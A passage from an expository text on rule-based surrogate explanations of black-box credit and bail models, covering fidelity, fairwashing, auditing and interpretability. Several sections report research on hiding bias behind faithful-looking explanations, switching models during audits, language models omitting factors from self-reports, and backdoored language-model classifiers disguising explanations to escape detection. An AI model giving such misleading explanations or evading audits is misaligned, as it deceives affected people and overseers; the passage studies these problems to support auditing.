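The surrogate's rules were somewhat longer than anchors, but they were more precise, covered at least about three times as many people, and took a small fraction of the time to compute. However, the averages leave out everyone who got no rule, which was 24 to 30 percent of people at the stricter minimum. The surrogate was unsure about these people or disagreed with the black box, so they are probably the hard cases, and the anchors method had to explain them too. Coverage at depth 3 likewise rises from 61 to 69 percent because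 the stricter minimum removes people with narrow rules from the average, not because any rule becomes broader.

The times also exclude preparation, such as training the surrogate. Excluding it is fair for a bank that trains one tree and then explains thousands of decisions, but less fair for an auditor with a single case. The comparison used only one dataset, and the researchers say they do not claim to outperform specialised methods.

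Their results show that local surrogates can also fail to produce a counterfactual rule. On South German credit data, the local trees agreed with the black box 95 percent of the time, but the tool found a counterfactual rule for only 65 percent of applicants. The researchers attribute this to neighbourhoods so narrow that they never reached the decision boundary. A tree trained only on refusals can reproduce them perfectly and contain no path to approval. Their neighbourhoods also varied only the numerical features. All four of the imaginary bank's facts are yes-or-no, so our applicant's neighbourhood would have contained only her.

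### One tree for every decision

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in the mid-1990s, is an early global surrogate. It grows one decision tree to imitate a whole neural network. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data as it goes deeper, because each split leaves fewer examples in each branch. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples that fit the branch it is working on and having the network classify them.

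The program always extends the branch where it expects to gain most, measured by

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose TREPAN were imitating the bank and had so far asked only about late payments. Half of all profiles go down each branch. The tree is wrong about one in eight of those with a late payment, which gives 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625. It is wrong about three in eight of the others, which gives 0.1875, so TREPAN would extend that branch first. If it then asked about heavy debt and refused everyone who had it, the tree would match the bank on 14 of the 16 profiles instead of 12.

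TREPAN can also test whether at least m of n conditions are true, which suits classifiers that add up points. Two such tests reproduce the bank's formula. The tree approves applicants with fewer than two of the four marks. It refuses the others if at least one of their marks is a late payment or heavy debt, and approves them if not. A tree that tests one fact at a time needs seven tests to reproduce the same formula. The shorter tree is not necessarily easier to use, because an applicant can't learn from "at least two of these four" which marks counted against her.

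### Sets of rules scored for agreement and size

The rules in a tree never overlap, so exactly one applies to each person. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a looser format in 2016, the decision set, in which a reader can understand each rule without reading the others. Their algorithm first collects a large pool of candidate rules and then searches for a high-scoring subset. The score rises with correct classifications and falls with extra rules, long rules and rules that overlap. They designed decision sets as standalone classifiers, but a decision set becomes a surrogate if the algorithm learns from a black box's outputs.

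Three rules, with eight conditions in total, imitate the bank's black box perfectly: approve anyone with neither a late payment nor heavy debt; approve anyone with no heavy debt, no new job and no low income; and approve anyone with no late payment, no new job and no low income. They refuse everyone else. A shorter set, with only two conditions, refuses anyone with a late payment, refuses anyone with heavy debt, and approves everyone else. It is wrong about two profiles: applicants whose only mark is a late payment, and applicants whose only mark is heavy debt.

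The algorithm's choice between the two sets depends on the penalty for length. If each condition counts as much as half a misclassified profile, the exact set gets 4 penalty points and the short set gets 3 (1 for its conditions and 2 for its misclassified profiles), so the algorithm chooses the short set. If each condition counts as much as a quarter of a misclassified profile, the exact set gets 2 points and the short set 2.5, so the algorithm chooses the exact set. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides whether some applicants receive a false rule.

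In 2019 Lakkaraju and colleagues adapted the idea to black boxes in a method called MUSE. In its explanations, an outer condition describes a group, such as applicants under 30, and inner rules describe how the black box treats people in that group. MUSE scores an explanation by its disagreements with the black box, the overlaps between its rules and its number of conditions, and the user can cap the number of rules. The user can also choose which features define the groups, so a loan officer who deals with young applicants could ask for an explanation organised by age. But the same choice lets someone steer attention away from an embarrassing feature, and experiments have shown that surrogates of this kind can mislead their readers.

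A global surrogate can be built from local rules instead of the whole dataset. GLocalX, which Setzu and colleagues published in 2021, takes local rules produced by LORE or a similar program and merges similar ones step by step. It accepts a merger only if the simpler set still imitates the black box well enough. Suppose the rule for one refused applicant is "if late payment and new job, then refuse", and the rule for another is "if late payment and low income, then refuse". Keeping only the shared condition gives "if late payment, then refuse", which covers both people. But it also covers the applicant with only a late payment, whom the bank approves, so the merged rule is inexact even though both original rules were exact. The global set could also inherit any errors in the local rules.

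### Selecting rules from a forest

Some black boxes consist of rules already, because every path through every tree in a random forest is a rule. The difficulty is that there are thousands of them. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, select a short list by integer programming, a way to optimise choices that must be whole numbers, here 1 for a rule that goes on the list and 0 for one that does not. Their program maximises

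λ Σ φⱼzⱼ − (1 − λ) Σ ξⱼzⱼ,

where the sums run over all the rules in the forest:

- zⱼ is 1 if rule j is on the list and 0 otherwise.
- φⱼ is the stability of rule j, which is high if many other rules in the forest use the same tests. For each pair of rules, the program divides twice the number of shared tests by the total number of tests in the two rules. It then adds up the results for rule j.
- ξⱼ is the loss of rule j: among the training cases it covers, the number that do not belong to the most common class.
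- λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between stability and loss. The researchers used 0.5 because other values made little difference.

The program rescales φ and ξ to make them comparable. Its two constraints are that every training case must satisfy exactly one rule on the list and that the list may contain at most ℓ rules.

Suppose a tiny forest contained three rules for the bank: refuse if there is a late payment; refuse if there is heavy debt but no late payment; and approve if there is neither. With one past applicant for each of the 16 profiles, the losses are 1, 1 and 0. The late-payment rule shares its one test with each of the other rules, which have two tests, so its stability is 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33. The other two rules share both their tests with each other, so each has a stability of 2/3 + 1 = 1.67. Together the rules cover every applicant exactly once, so they satisfy the constraint.

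The loss counts errors against the true classes in the training data, not against the forest's outputs. For a lender, the true class would be whether a customer repaid. If the forest wrongly predicts that a reliable group of customers will default, a list that classifies them correctly has a lower loss, even though it misdescribes the forest. The lender would have refused these customers by mistake, and a list chosen this way could fail to explain why.

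In tests on 14 datasets, with forests of 500 trees and lists of at most four rules, Bonasera and Carrizosa's lists disagreed with the forest on 10.7 percent of cases. Among three older extraction methods, the rate was 5.4 percent for SIRUS, 9.7 percent for RuleFit and 17.9 percent for NodeHarvest. Bonasera and Carrizosa's lists reused at least one test from 35.5 percent of the trees, compared with 6.4 percent for SIRUS. So a list can reuse tests from more of a forest's trees and still match its decisions less often. The rate of disagreement matters more to someone who wants to predict the forest's decisions.

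The guarantee that exactly one rule applies holds only for the training cases. A new applicant might satisfy two rules on the list, or none. If two rules apply, the program uses the one that covered more of the training data, and if none applies, it predicts the most common class. At a lender that approves most people, a refused applicant who fits none of the rules would therefore get a prediction of approval and no reason for her refusal. Bonasera and Carrizosa point out that the original forest can still classify such people, but the forest is the black box that the rules were meant to explain.

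### Rules that no past case contradicts

Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, object that rules from surrogates can embarrass the lender who sends them. A customer who hears that the bank refused her because her credit history was too short may know somebody with a shorter history who got a loan. They therefore look for a rule that fits the applicant and has no exception anywhere in the lender's records. Their program maximises

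w_s × support − w_c × number of conditions.

Support is the number of past cases to which the rule applies. The weights w_s and w_c set the relative importance of having more support and having fewer conditions. If w_s is 1 and w_c is 10, for example, one fewer condition counts as much as ten more cases of support. The rule must be true of the applicant, must not exceed a maximum number of conditions, and must not apply to any past case that received the other outcome.

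The last constraint turns the search into a version of the classic minimum set cover problem. Suppose the imaginary bank has all 16 profiles on file, six of them approved. Requiring a late payment excludes five of the six. The sixth applicant's only mark is a late payment, so also requiring a new job excludes them too. The result is "all 4 people with a late payment and a new job were refused". Set cover is NP-hard, but modern solvers work well on problems of a practical size.

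The researchers tested the method on eight kinds of model, using 9,871 applications for home-equity credit lines that the credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition. With numerical features left as they were, the rules had on average 2.1 conditions and applied to 1,020 past cases. Each took less than 30 seconds to compute. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) quotes one of these rules: the model predicted default for all 594 people with an external risk estimate of at most 63 and an average of at most 48 months on file.

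The guarantee covers only past applicants. Suppose nobody with only a late payment had ever applied to the imaginary bank. "All 7 people with a late payment were refused" would then be consistent with every record, but the next applicant could be the first exception. This is less likely when a rule applies to many people. If a rule chosen in advance had held for 594 random applicants in a row, we could be 95 percent confident that at most 0.5 percent of similar applicants would be exceptions. But 5 percent of the rules in the FICO test applied to 13 people or fewer, and for 13 people the same calculation allows up to 21 percent. Both figures are optimistic because the program searches the records for rules without exceptions, rather than choosing rules in advance, and some of the rules it finds will have no exceptions only by luck.

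Consistency also does not show that the model used the features in the rule. For instance, a rule that cites the broker from the earlier examples would pass the test without giving the reason anyone was refused. Rudin and Shaposhnik call their rules "summary-explanations" because of this limitation. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes an earlier version of the method, likewise presents the rules as patterns in a model's predictions.

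Surrogates trained on real records can make the same substitution. Guidotti and colleagues give a LORE rule for COMPAS records that predicts high risk for an African-American repeat offender aged 39 or under, and the later article suggests that a judge could use such a rule to discover bias. Rudin and Shaposhnik warn that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a rule could include race even if the classifier never used it. They argue that ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS. Unlike methods that fit a rule to past decisions, LORE changes features separately and checks how the black box responds, so it is less exposed to this problem than a surrogate trained only on real records.

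The sentence about the 594 people could mislead in another way. It means that a model predicted they would default, but an applicant might easily think they actually did. A rule only has to match the model's predictions, so it can hold without exception even if many of those people would have repaid.

*Explaining with Greater Support* relaxes the requirement by allowing a rule a limited share of exceptions if it then applies to more people. With all 16 profiles on file and a required consistency of 85 percent, the bank could again send "if late payment, then refuse", which held for 7 of the 8 people it applied to. This is the same rule as the anchor at a threshold of 0.85, but the bank would have found it in its own records without querying the classifier. A regulator who held those records could also find the rule, but the applicant could not, because she has only her own file.

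## Fidelity: what it means for a rule to match the model

A rule that the imaginary bank finds in its own records can agree with every past decision and still rely on a feature the classifier never used. "Matching the model" can mean giving the same outcomes, relying on the same features, or following the same process. The usual measure of fidelity tests only the outcomes.

### Outcomes, features and process

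A rule that matches the model's outcomes but uses different features can hide discrimination. Suppose a second bank refuses every applicant born abroad and no one else, and the applicants born abroad are also the only ones who live in the harbour district. The rule "if the applicant lives in the harbour district, then refuse" has a fidelity of 100 percent and never mentions place of birth. Only an invented applicant, such as one born abroad but living in the city centre, would expose the difference. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses the same idea in a proof, where two features always have equal values, the classifier tests one and the explanation tests the other. The classifier and the explanation therefore agree on every case that can occur.

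A rule can also match the model's outcomes and features but not its process. The ordered list that could replace the imaginary bank's formula gives the same answer for all 16 profiles and uses the same four facts, but it contains no points. If the bank raised its threshold from 3 to 4, a late payment and a new job would no longer lead to refusal. Someone could work this out from the formula but not from the list alone.

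Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement on outcomes, from internal fidelity, which is agreement on the decision process. Internal fidelity is much harder to measure. A common check is to rank the features by importance in both models and calculate how closely the rankings agree. This mostly tests whether the models rely on the same features, since two models can rank them identically and still combine them differently.

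### Whose cases count

As with anchors, the match between a rule and a model depends on the mix of applicants. The precision of "if late payment, then refuse" would fall from 7/8 to 1/2 if half of the applicants with a late payment had no other mark against them. Mullins therefore includes the measure over cases in the definition of an explanation scheme, along with the set of possible cases and the permitted shape of a rule.

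A high average can also come mostly from easy cases. The summary "refuse everyone with a late payment and approve everyone else" matches the bank on 75 percent of equally likely profiles. Suppose instead that 80 percent of applicants have no marks, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 15 profiles. The summary's fidelity rises to about 95 percent, but it still predicts only 70 percent of the refusals. A lender that reported one figure for all applicants would hide how often the summary fails for refused applicants, the people who need an explanation.

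Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a gap of this kind in housing data from California, using a linear surrogate rather than rules. The black box f was a neural network trained on the middle 80 percent of the income distribution. The fidelity of the surrogate g was

λ = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)),

which is 1 for a perfect imitation and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always giving the network's average output. It was about 0.65 for the middle group and for the highest-income tenth, but only 0.289 for the lowest-income tenth.

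The result of a test also depends on whether it counts only the people who receive a rule or everyone the rule describes. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines a measure for each. Consistency measures how often people who receive the same explanation get the same outcome. Sufficiency measures this for everyone who fits the explanation, whether or not they received it. If the imaginary bank sends "if late payment, then refuse" only to people it has refused, the rule's consistency is necessarily perfect, but its sufficiency is 87.5 percent, the same as its precision.

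### Faithful accounts of bad decisions

A rule can match the bank's decisions perfectly even if many of those decisions are mistakes. If the bank refuses 100 people because they have a late payment and a new job, and 70 of them would have repaid, the rule describes every decision correctly although 70 were wrong. Similarly, a faithful account of a biased program doesn't justify using it, and is evidence against whoever does.

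Eshbaugh's tests show that a surrogate can match a model closely but fit the data much less well. On medical insurance data, a neural network explained 87 percent of the variation in costs, and an ordinary linear regression explained 78 percent. A linear surrogate matched the network with a fidelity of 0.92 but explained only 67 percent of the variation in costs. Anyone who wanted to learn about medical costs would have done better to fit the regression than to use the surrogate.

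By contrast, in the highest-income tenth of the housing data, the surrogate predicted the true values better than the network did. A lender whose surrogate was more accurate than its model could give an applicant a sensible reason for a poor decision by the model.

### Rule sets that hid race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether high-fidelity explanations could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features for each defendant. They first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

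The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. One of its rules classified African-American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was itself a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and find out what they thought of it when they knew how it worked.

For the other participants, they adapted MUSE, the surrogate method described earlier, to let them ban some features from an explanation and favour others. They produced three explanations of the same model and randomly assigned each of 41 students to see either one of the explanations or the model itself. They then asked the students whether, based on what they saw, they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it".

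| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the wanted features only | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

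Fidelity doesn't explain these differences, because it was nearly the same for all three explanations. The students' written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. Every student had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but it evidently didn't help much. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a difference between 10 and 88 percent is hard to attribute to chance.

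The trick works because other facts can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a rule set without the banned features can disagree with the model on no more than

a + 2r + g

of cases. Here a is the disagreement of the best unrestricted rule set, and r is the disagreement between the original model and the best model that doesn't use the banned features. The last term, g, is the extra disagreement that comes from banning those features from a rule set that imitates this second model. It should be close to zero, since that model doesn't use them anyway. If a and r are both 1 percent and g is zero, the sanitised rule set is wrong about the model at most 3 percent of the time. The more accurately the remaining features reveal a person's race, the smaller r becomes and the harder it is to catch the omission by measuring fidelity.

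### Fair-looking rules for unfair models

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program, LaundryML, that searches for flattering explanations automatically. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. If a model approved 40 percent of men and 27 percent of women, for example, its unfairness would be 0.13. LaundryML builds ordered lists of rules and looks for those that minimise

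(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Raising β makes the list look fairer but usually lowers its fidelity. λ penalises long lists. The program produces many lists, 50 per setting in these tests, and a dishonest company could pick the most convenient one.

The researchers imagined a group of people suing over their decisions and demanding one explanation for all of them. They trained random forests on income data and on ProPublica's reoffending data. Among the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest, they chose the one that agreed with it most often:

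| Data | Unfairness of the forest | Unfairness of the list | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The reoffending list disagrees with the forest on a quarter of outcomes, so a lawyer who checked it would probably notice. The income list is more worrying because an explanation can hide a gap of this size with very little disagreement. If women were a third of the group, changing 2.4 percent of all outcomes would reduce the unfairness from 0.13 to 0.058.

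LaundryML also produced individual explanations for 2,634 women and 285 black defendants with unfavourable outcomes. At the highest β, it found a list for each person that gave the same outcome as the forest. For the women, these lists showed no unfairness among similar cases. But each list only had to agree with the forest about the person who complained. That is a very weak test, and it is the only one that someone who knows just her own case can apply.

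Checking an explanation's fidelity on new people, or on the model after its next update, is an unreliable way to detect manipulation. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested both checks on four datasets, with rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions as explanations. The logistic regressions could be half as unfair as the models and still agree with them on more than 90 percent of cases in three datasets, and on more than 81 percent in COMPAS. Their fidelity was similar for people they had not been designed for. In one example from the income data, an explanation made for a neural network agreed with it 95 percent of the time, and with three other kinds of model 93 to 95 percent of the time.

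They suggest calculating the range of unfairness among explanations above a given fidelity. If the range is wide, as it was for the income data, a company has a lot of room to choose an explanation that makes its model look fairer than it is. The range measures the opportunity to cheat, so it cannot show whether a particular company has cheated.

### Exact rules with unused conditions

A rule can conceal how a model works even if it has no exceptions. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a method meant to let lenders use readable models without helping competitors copy them. The method adds conditions to the rule the model applied, choosing ones that are true of the applicant and make the rule cover as few past cases as possible. If the model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, the explanation might be "income below $5,000 and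 aged 20 or under".

In the imaginary bank's letter, "late payment and new job" could become "late payment, new job and no heavy debt". The longer rule is still exact, but it covers 2 profiles instead of 4, and it suggests that having no heavy debt counted against her. An abductive explanation could not include the extra condition.

Zhong and colleagues call such rules completely faithful. They argue that the lender could have split its own rule in two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone else, without changing any decision. They are right that the decisions would be the same, but age had no effect on them, and a young applicant who received this explanation could reasonably suspect age discrimination. They want the letter to include a note that other reasons may exist, but it would also need to include a note that some of the stated conditions may not have mattered.

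### Auditing explanations from outside

People who distrust a lender could pool the letters explaining its decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many letters they would need. The auditor in the paper sees the outcomes and explanations given to a random sample of people, but cannot submit invented cases. The auditor estimates how many people received an explanation that is wrong for more than a chosen percentage, such as 5 percent, of the cases it covers.

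The number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is now the coverage of the narrowest explanation. Earlier, it took 59 refusals in a row to support a precision of 95 percent for the rule "late payment and new job". That rule covers a quarter of the profiles, so finding 59 people who fit it would take about 240 random applicants. The average anchor for the rearrest network covered 1.1 percent of people, so finding 59 who fit it would take about 5,400. A rule that fixed 20 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population, would need about 62 million.

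Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor cannot, in general, rely on combining small amounts of evidence about many narrow rules. For any auditing method, there is a classifier and a set of explanations for which the method's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time when it has too few cases. Dasgupta and colleagues likewise found that faithfulness can be impossible to verify when there are too many different explanations.

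Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think outsiders can audit anchors for ordinary tables with few features, which gives some reason for optimism about loan files. But they consider passing such an audit necessary for trust, not sufficient. The explanations that hid race and gender from the law students would do well in one, because they agreed with the model about 98 percent of the time. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model itself.

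With that access, an auditor could change only an applicant's race and see whether the outcome changed. This would expose a model that uses race directly, even if its explanations don't mention race, but not one that uses the harbour district as a stand-in for place of birth. To detect that, an auditor would have to look separately at how the model treats each group.

### Questions, proofs and unannounced checks

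Another remedy is to let readers ask their own questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students explore the bail model with MUSE, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the remedy works only if the provider allows questions about race.

Cryptography offers some protection against a provider that uses one model for decisions and another for explanations. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a bank publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends the customer an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets her verify that the decision and the explanation both came from the committed model, without revealing anything else about that model. The customer and the bank each contribute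 to the random number that determines the samples used to compute the explanation, so the bank cannot keep drawing samples until it likes the explanation.

For small neural networks, producing a proof for a LIME explanation based on 300 samples took up to 1.5 minutes, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. An anchor search can take thousands of queries, so a proof for a rule would probably take longer to produce. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a bank from training the model itself to make biased decisions and give innocent explanations. The proof shows that the bank followed the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure gives a faithful result.

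A company can also behave well only during an audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that auditors usually have to announce an audit, which gives a platform time to switch to a more lenient model. It proposes that auditors compare the model's answers with their own labelled cases. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites an unannounced change to Facebook's algorithm during a study of polarization in 2020.

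Detecting false answers directly takes a lot of preparation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained a detector to recognise when a developer secretly answers about a different case from the one in the question. The training used examples of honest and manipulated answers from about 1,050 classifiers, each with only five features. A regulator would need comparable examples for models like the bank's.

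An auditor's choice of checks also affects what the provider discloses. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied language models that report which factors influenced their answers, when an auditor can check only some of those factors. If the checks depend on what the report mentions, a model can benefit from leaving a factor out. Choosing a small share of the checks independently of the report removes that incentive without increasing the total. An auditor of the imaginary bank who tested only the two facts in its letter would miss the low income, but a few random tests of the other features could reveal it.

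The hardest thing to verify is still whether the stated reason caused the decision. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) tested language-model classifiers that attackers had tampered with so that a hidden trigger changed the outcome. Comparing the explanation with the input often revealed the tampering, because the two did not fit. Checking whether the cited text supported the outcome worked only partly, and attackers who also disguised the explanation could still escape detection. The paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates" and does not settle what caused the decision.

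## Interpretability and what it costs in fidelity

Five rules reproduce the imaginary bank's formula exactly. The bank refuses anyone with a late payment and heavy debt, a late payment and a new job, a late payment and a low income, heavy debt and a new job, or heavy debt and a low income. Few customers would remember all five. "We refuse people with a late payment or heavy debt" is easier to remember, but it is wrong about two of the 16 profiles. Shortening a set of rules usually makes it match the model less closely, though how much less varies a great deal from model to model. It is also not obvious which rules people find easy to use.

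### Counting rules and conditions

Measuring how well people can use an explanation requires people. Researchers who want a quicker measure count the rules, the conditions in them and the cases to which more than one rule applies, known as the overlap. For a decision tree they also count the depth, which is the number of tests on the longest path. These are the counts for four exact versions of the bank's formula:

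| Version | Rules, lines or paths | Conditions or tests | Most in one rule, line or path | Profiles that satisfy several rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for refusal, otherwise approve | 5 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Rules for approval, otherwise refuse | 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Ordered list | 5 | 6 | 2 | None, since the first match decides |
| Decision tree | 8 | 7 | 4 | None |

No version is simplest on every count. The ordered list has the fewest conditions, but its lines make sense only in order.

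These counts also measure only part of what makes an explanation good. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, divide interpretability into parsimony (compactness) and clarity (giving a single rationale, and similar rationales for similar cases). They note that clarity still lacks good numerical measures. They divide fidelity into soundness (being true to the model) and completeness (giving enough information to work out the output for any input). The bank's letter, "late payment and new job, so we refused", is short and sound. It is not complete, because the applicant cannot use it to work out what the bank would decide about most other people. It isn't very clear either, because a letter about her late payment and low income would have been equally true.

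### What slows readers down

The format of the rules matters as well as their number. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features as the bank's formula does. People answered questions more accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and voted them the easiest to use. A full table is practical only for small models, though. The bank's has 16 cells, and each additional yes-or-no fact would double that number.

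Two related experiments varied the rules themselves. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online and asked them to check whether recommendations followed from rules about what an alien likes to eat or which medicines suit it. Each question concerned a different alien, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people and added two tasks, which were predicting the recommendation and saying whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was right. After both teams excluded people who failed the practice questions, 452 participants remained in the first experiment and 367 in the second.

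They estimated how many seconds each change added to the time a correct answer took:

| Change to the rules | Recipes, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
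| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did. Repeating a condition had little effect, and in the 2019 study that effect was too small to distinguish from chance. People were faster when the rules spelled out a recurring combination of conditions each time than when they gave it a name, although both teams had expected names to help. The bank could define "unsteady earnings" as a new job or a low income and replace its five rules with two, one refusing anyone with a late payment and heavy debt, and one refusing anyone with unsteady earnings and either a late payment or heavy debt. The two rules are simpler by most measures, but the experiments suggest that customers would read them faster if the bank wrote "a new job or a low income" instead of "unsteady earnings".

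The rules' complexity had much less effect on accuracy. None of the changes affected it significantly in the 2019 study, but a few did in the 2018 study. In the medical version of the 2018 study, people made fewer mistakes when there were more new concepts, perhaps because they had to concentrate. Long rules may still confuse people. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably showed up as extra time. The participants had also passed a practice test, unlike people who receive a refusal letter.

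The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. In the 2019 experiments on rule length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to predict a recommendation, and they got more of them wrong. Lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9 seconds. A refused applicant who asks whether a settled job would have helped is asking the harder kind of question, and a shorter rule may not help her much.

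Lage and colleagues also asked people how hard each explanation was to use. Participants mostly gave harder ratings to explanations that took them longer to respond to, but they earned more per hour if they worked faster, so they had a reason to dislike explanations that slowed them down.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

People may find a short rule easy to apply and still not believe it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim measure comprehensibility by how few mistakes people make in applying a model, and define plausibility as how likely people are to accept it. They showed online workers pairs of rules, usually one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases. The rules were about traffic deaths, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous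 mushrooms. The workers judged which rule in each pair was more plausible, without checking whether either was correct.

Five experiments, with nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people, found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules. For two of the four topics, people weakly preferred longer ones. The researchers relate this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific combination of facts more probable than one of those facts alone. A rule's content also matters. In earlier work, people found it plausible that a city has a high quality of life if many events take place there, but not if it has produced at least one record and has at least 22 companies.

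The researchers deliberately chose topics in which the workers had no expertise. A loan applicant knows her own finances and may be harder to persuade with an extra condition. Still, the result is a reason not to judge explanations by how readily people accept them. If the bank changed its letter to "late payment, new job and no heavy debt", the applicant might find it more convincing, even though the lack of heavy debt counted in her favour.

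### The trade-off at the bank

The trade-off becomes an optimisation problem once somebody decides what a condition costs. The task is to find the set of rules g that minimises

disagreement(g) + λ × size(g),

where disagreement is the share of cases on which the rules and the model differ, and size is the number of conditions. λ is the amount of extra disagreement worth accepting to save one condition. These are the sets of refusal rules that can win at the bank, if it approves everyone the rules do not cover:

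| Who is refused, according to the rules | Conditions | Agreement with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 62.5% |
| Anyone with a late payment | 1 | 75% |
| Anyone with a late payment, and anyone with heavy debt | 2 | 87.5% |
| Anyone with a late payment, with heavy debt and a new job, or with heavy debt and a low income | 5 | 93.75% |
| Anyone with one of the five pairs | 10 | 100% |

The first two conditions add 12.5 percentage points of fidelity each, the next three about 2 points each, and the last five 1.25 each. If λ is 0.05, "late payment or heavy debt" has the lowest total, 0.125 + 0.10 = 0.225, compared with 0.30 for "late payment" and 0.50 for the exact set. The exact set has the lowest total only if λ is below 0.0125.

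The percentages don't show who is harmed by an error. The rule "late payment or heavy debt" is wrong only about people the bank approves, who never get a refusal letter. But it also misleads the applicant the bank refused, because it leaves out that she could be approved with a settled job and a higher income.

### Trade-offs in real data

Most published tests report one point on this curve, such as the agreement achieved by a list of at most four rules. Bonasera and Carrizosa oppose judging an explanation method on a single point, since a method that does well with four rules might do badly with ten.

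How much longer exact rules are than anchors varies across datasets. In the audit of anchors by Ignatiev and colleagues, exact rules for the lending data were barely longer, so a lender with that model could give its customers exact rules with almost no added length. For the German credit data, even the shortest exact rules had nearly three times as many conditions as anchors, so a lender would have to send much longer letters or accept rules with exceptions.

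Simple rules lose even more fidelity when they explain models trained on text or on records of people's behaviour. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which it took hundreds of rules to imitate a text classifier closely. One reason is that a rule about a single feature covers so few people. In a study that predicted personal traits from Facebook likes, users had liked an average of 170 pages out of 55,814.

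Ramon and colleagues therefore group the features into broader categories, such as all pages about machine learning, and write the rules in terms of those. Rules about categories imitated the original models better than rules about single pages or words. But each category is a new concept for the reader, and new concepts slowed people down most in the experiments with aliens. The researchers did not test their rules on people, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to people using them.

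### Whether short rules must misstate accurate models

The general claim that short rules misstate accurate models rests on three premises:

1. An accurate model of something as complicated as loan repayment uses many features.
2. A short rule can mention only a few of them.
3. A rule that omits a feature the model uses is wrong about some cases.

The third premise is provable for a summary of the whole model. If a low income ever changes the decision, there must be two applicants who differ only in income and get different decisions. A summary that ignores income treats them alike, so it is wrong about one of them. The bank has two such pairs. People with only a late payment or only heavy debt get a loan, but they would not if they also had a low income. Any summary that omits income is therefore wrong about at least two of the 16 profiles. "Late payment or heavy debt" is wrong about exactly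 two, even though it also omits the new job. Once the bank has left out either income or the new job, leaving out the other adds no errors.

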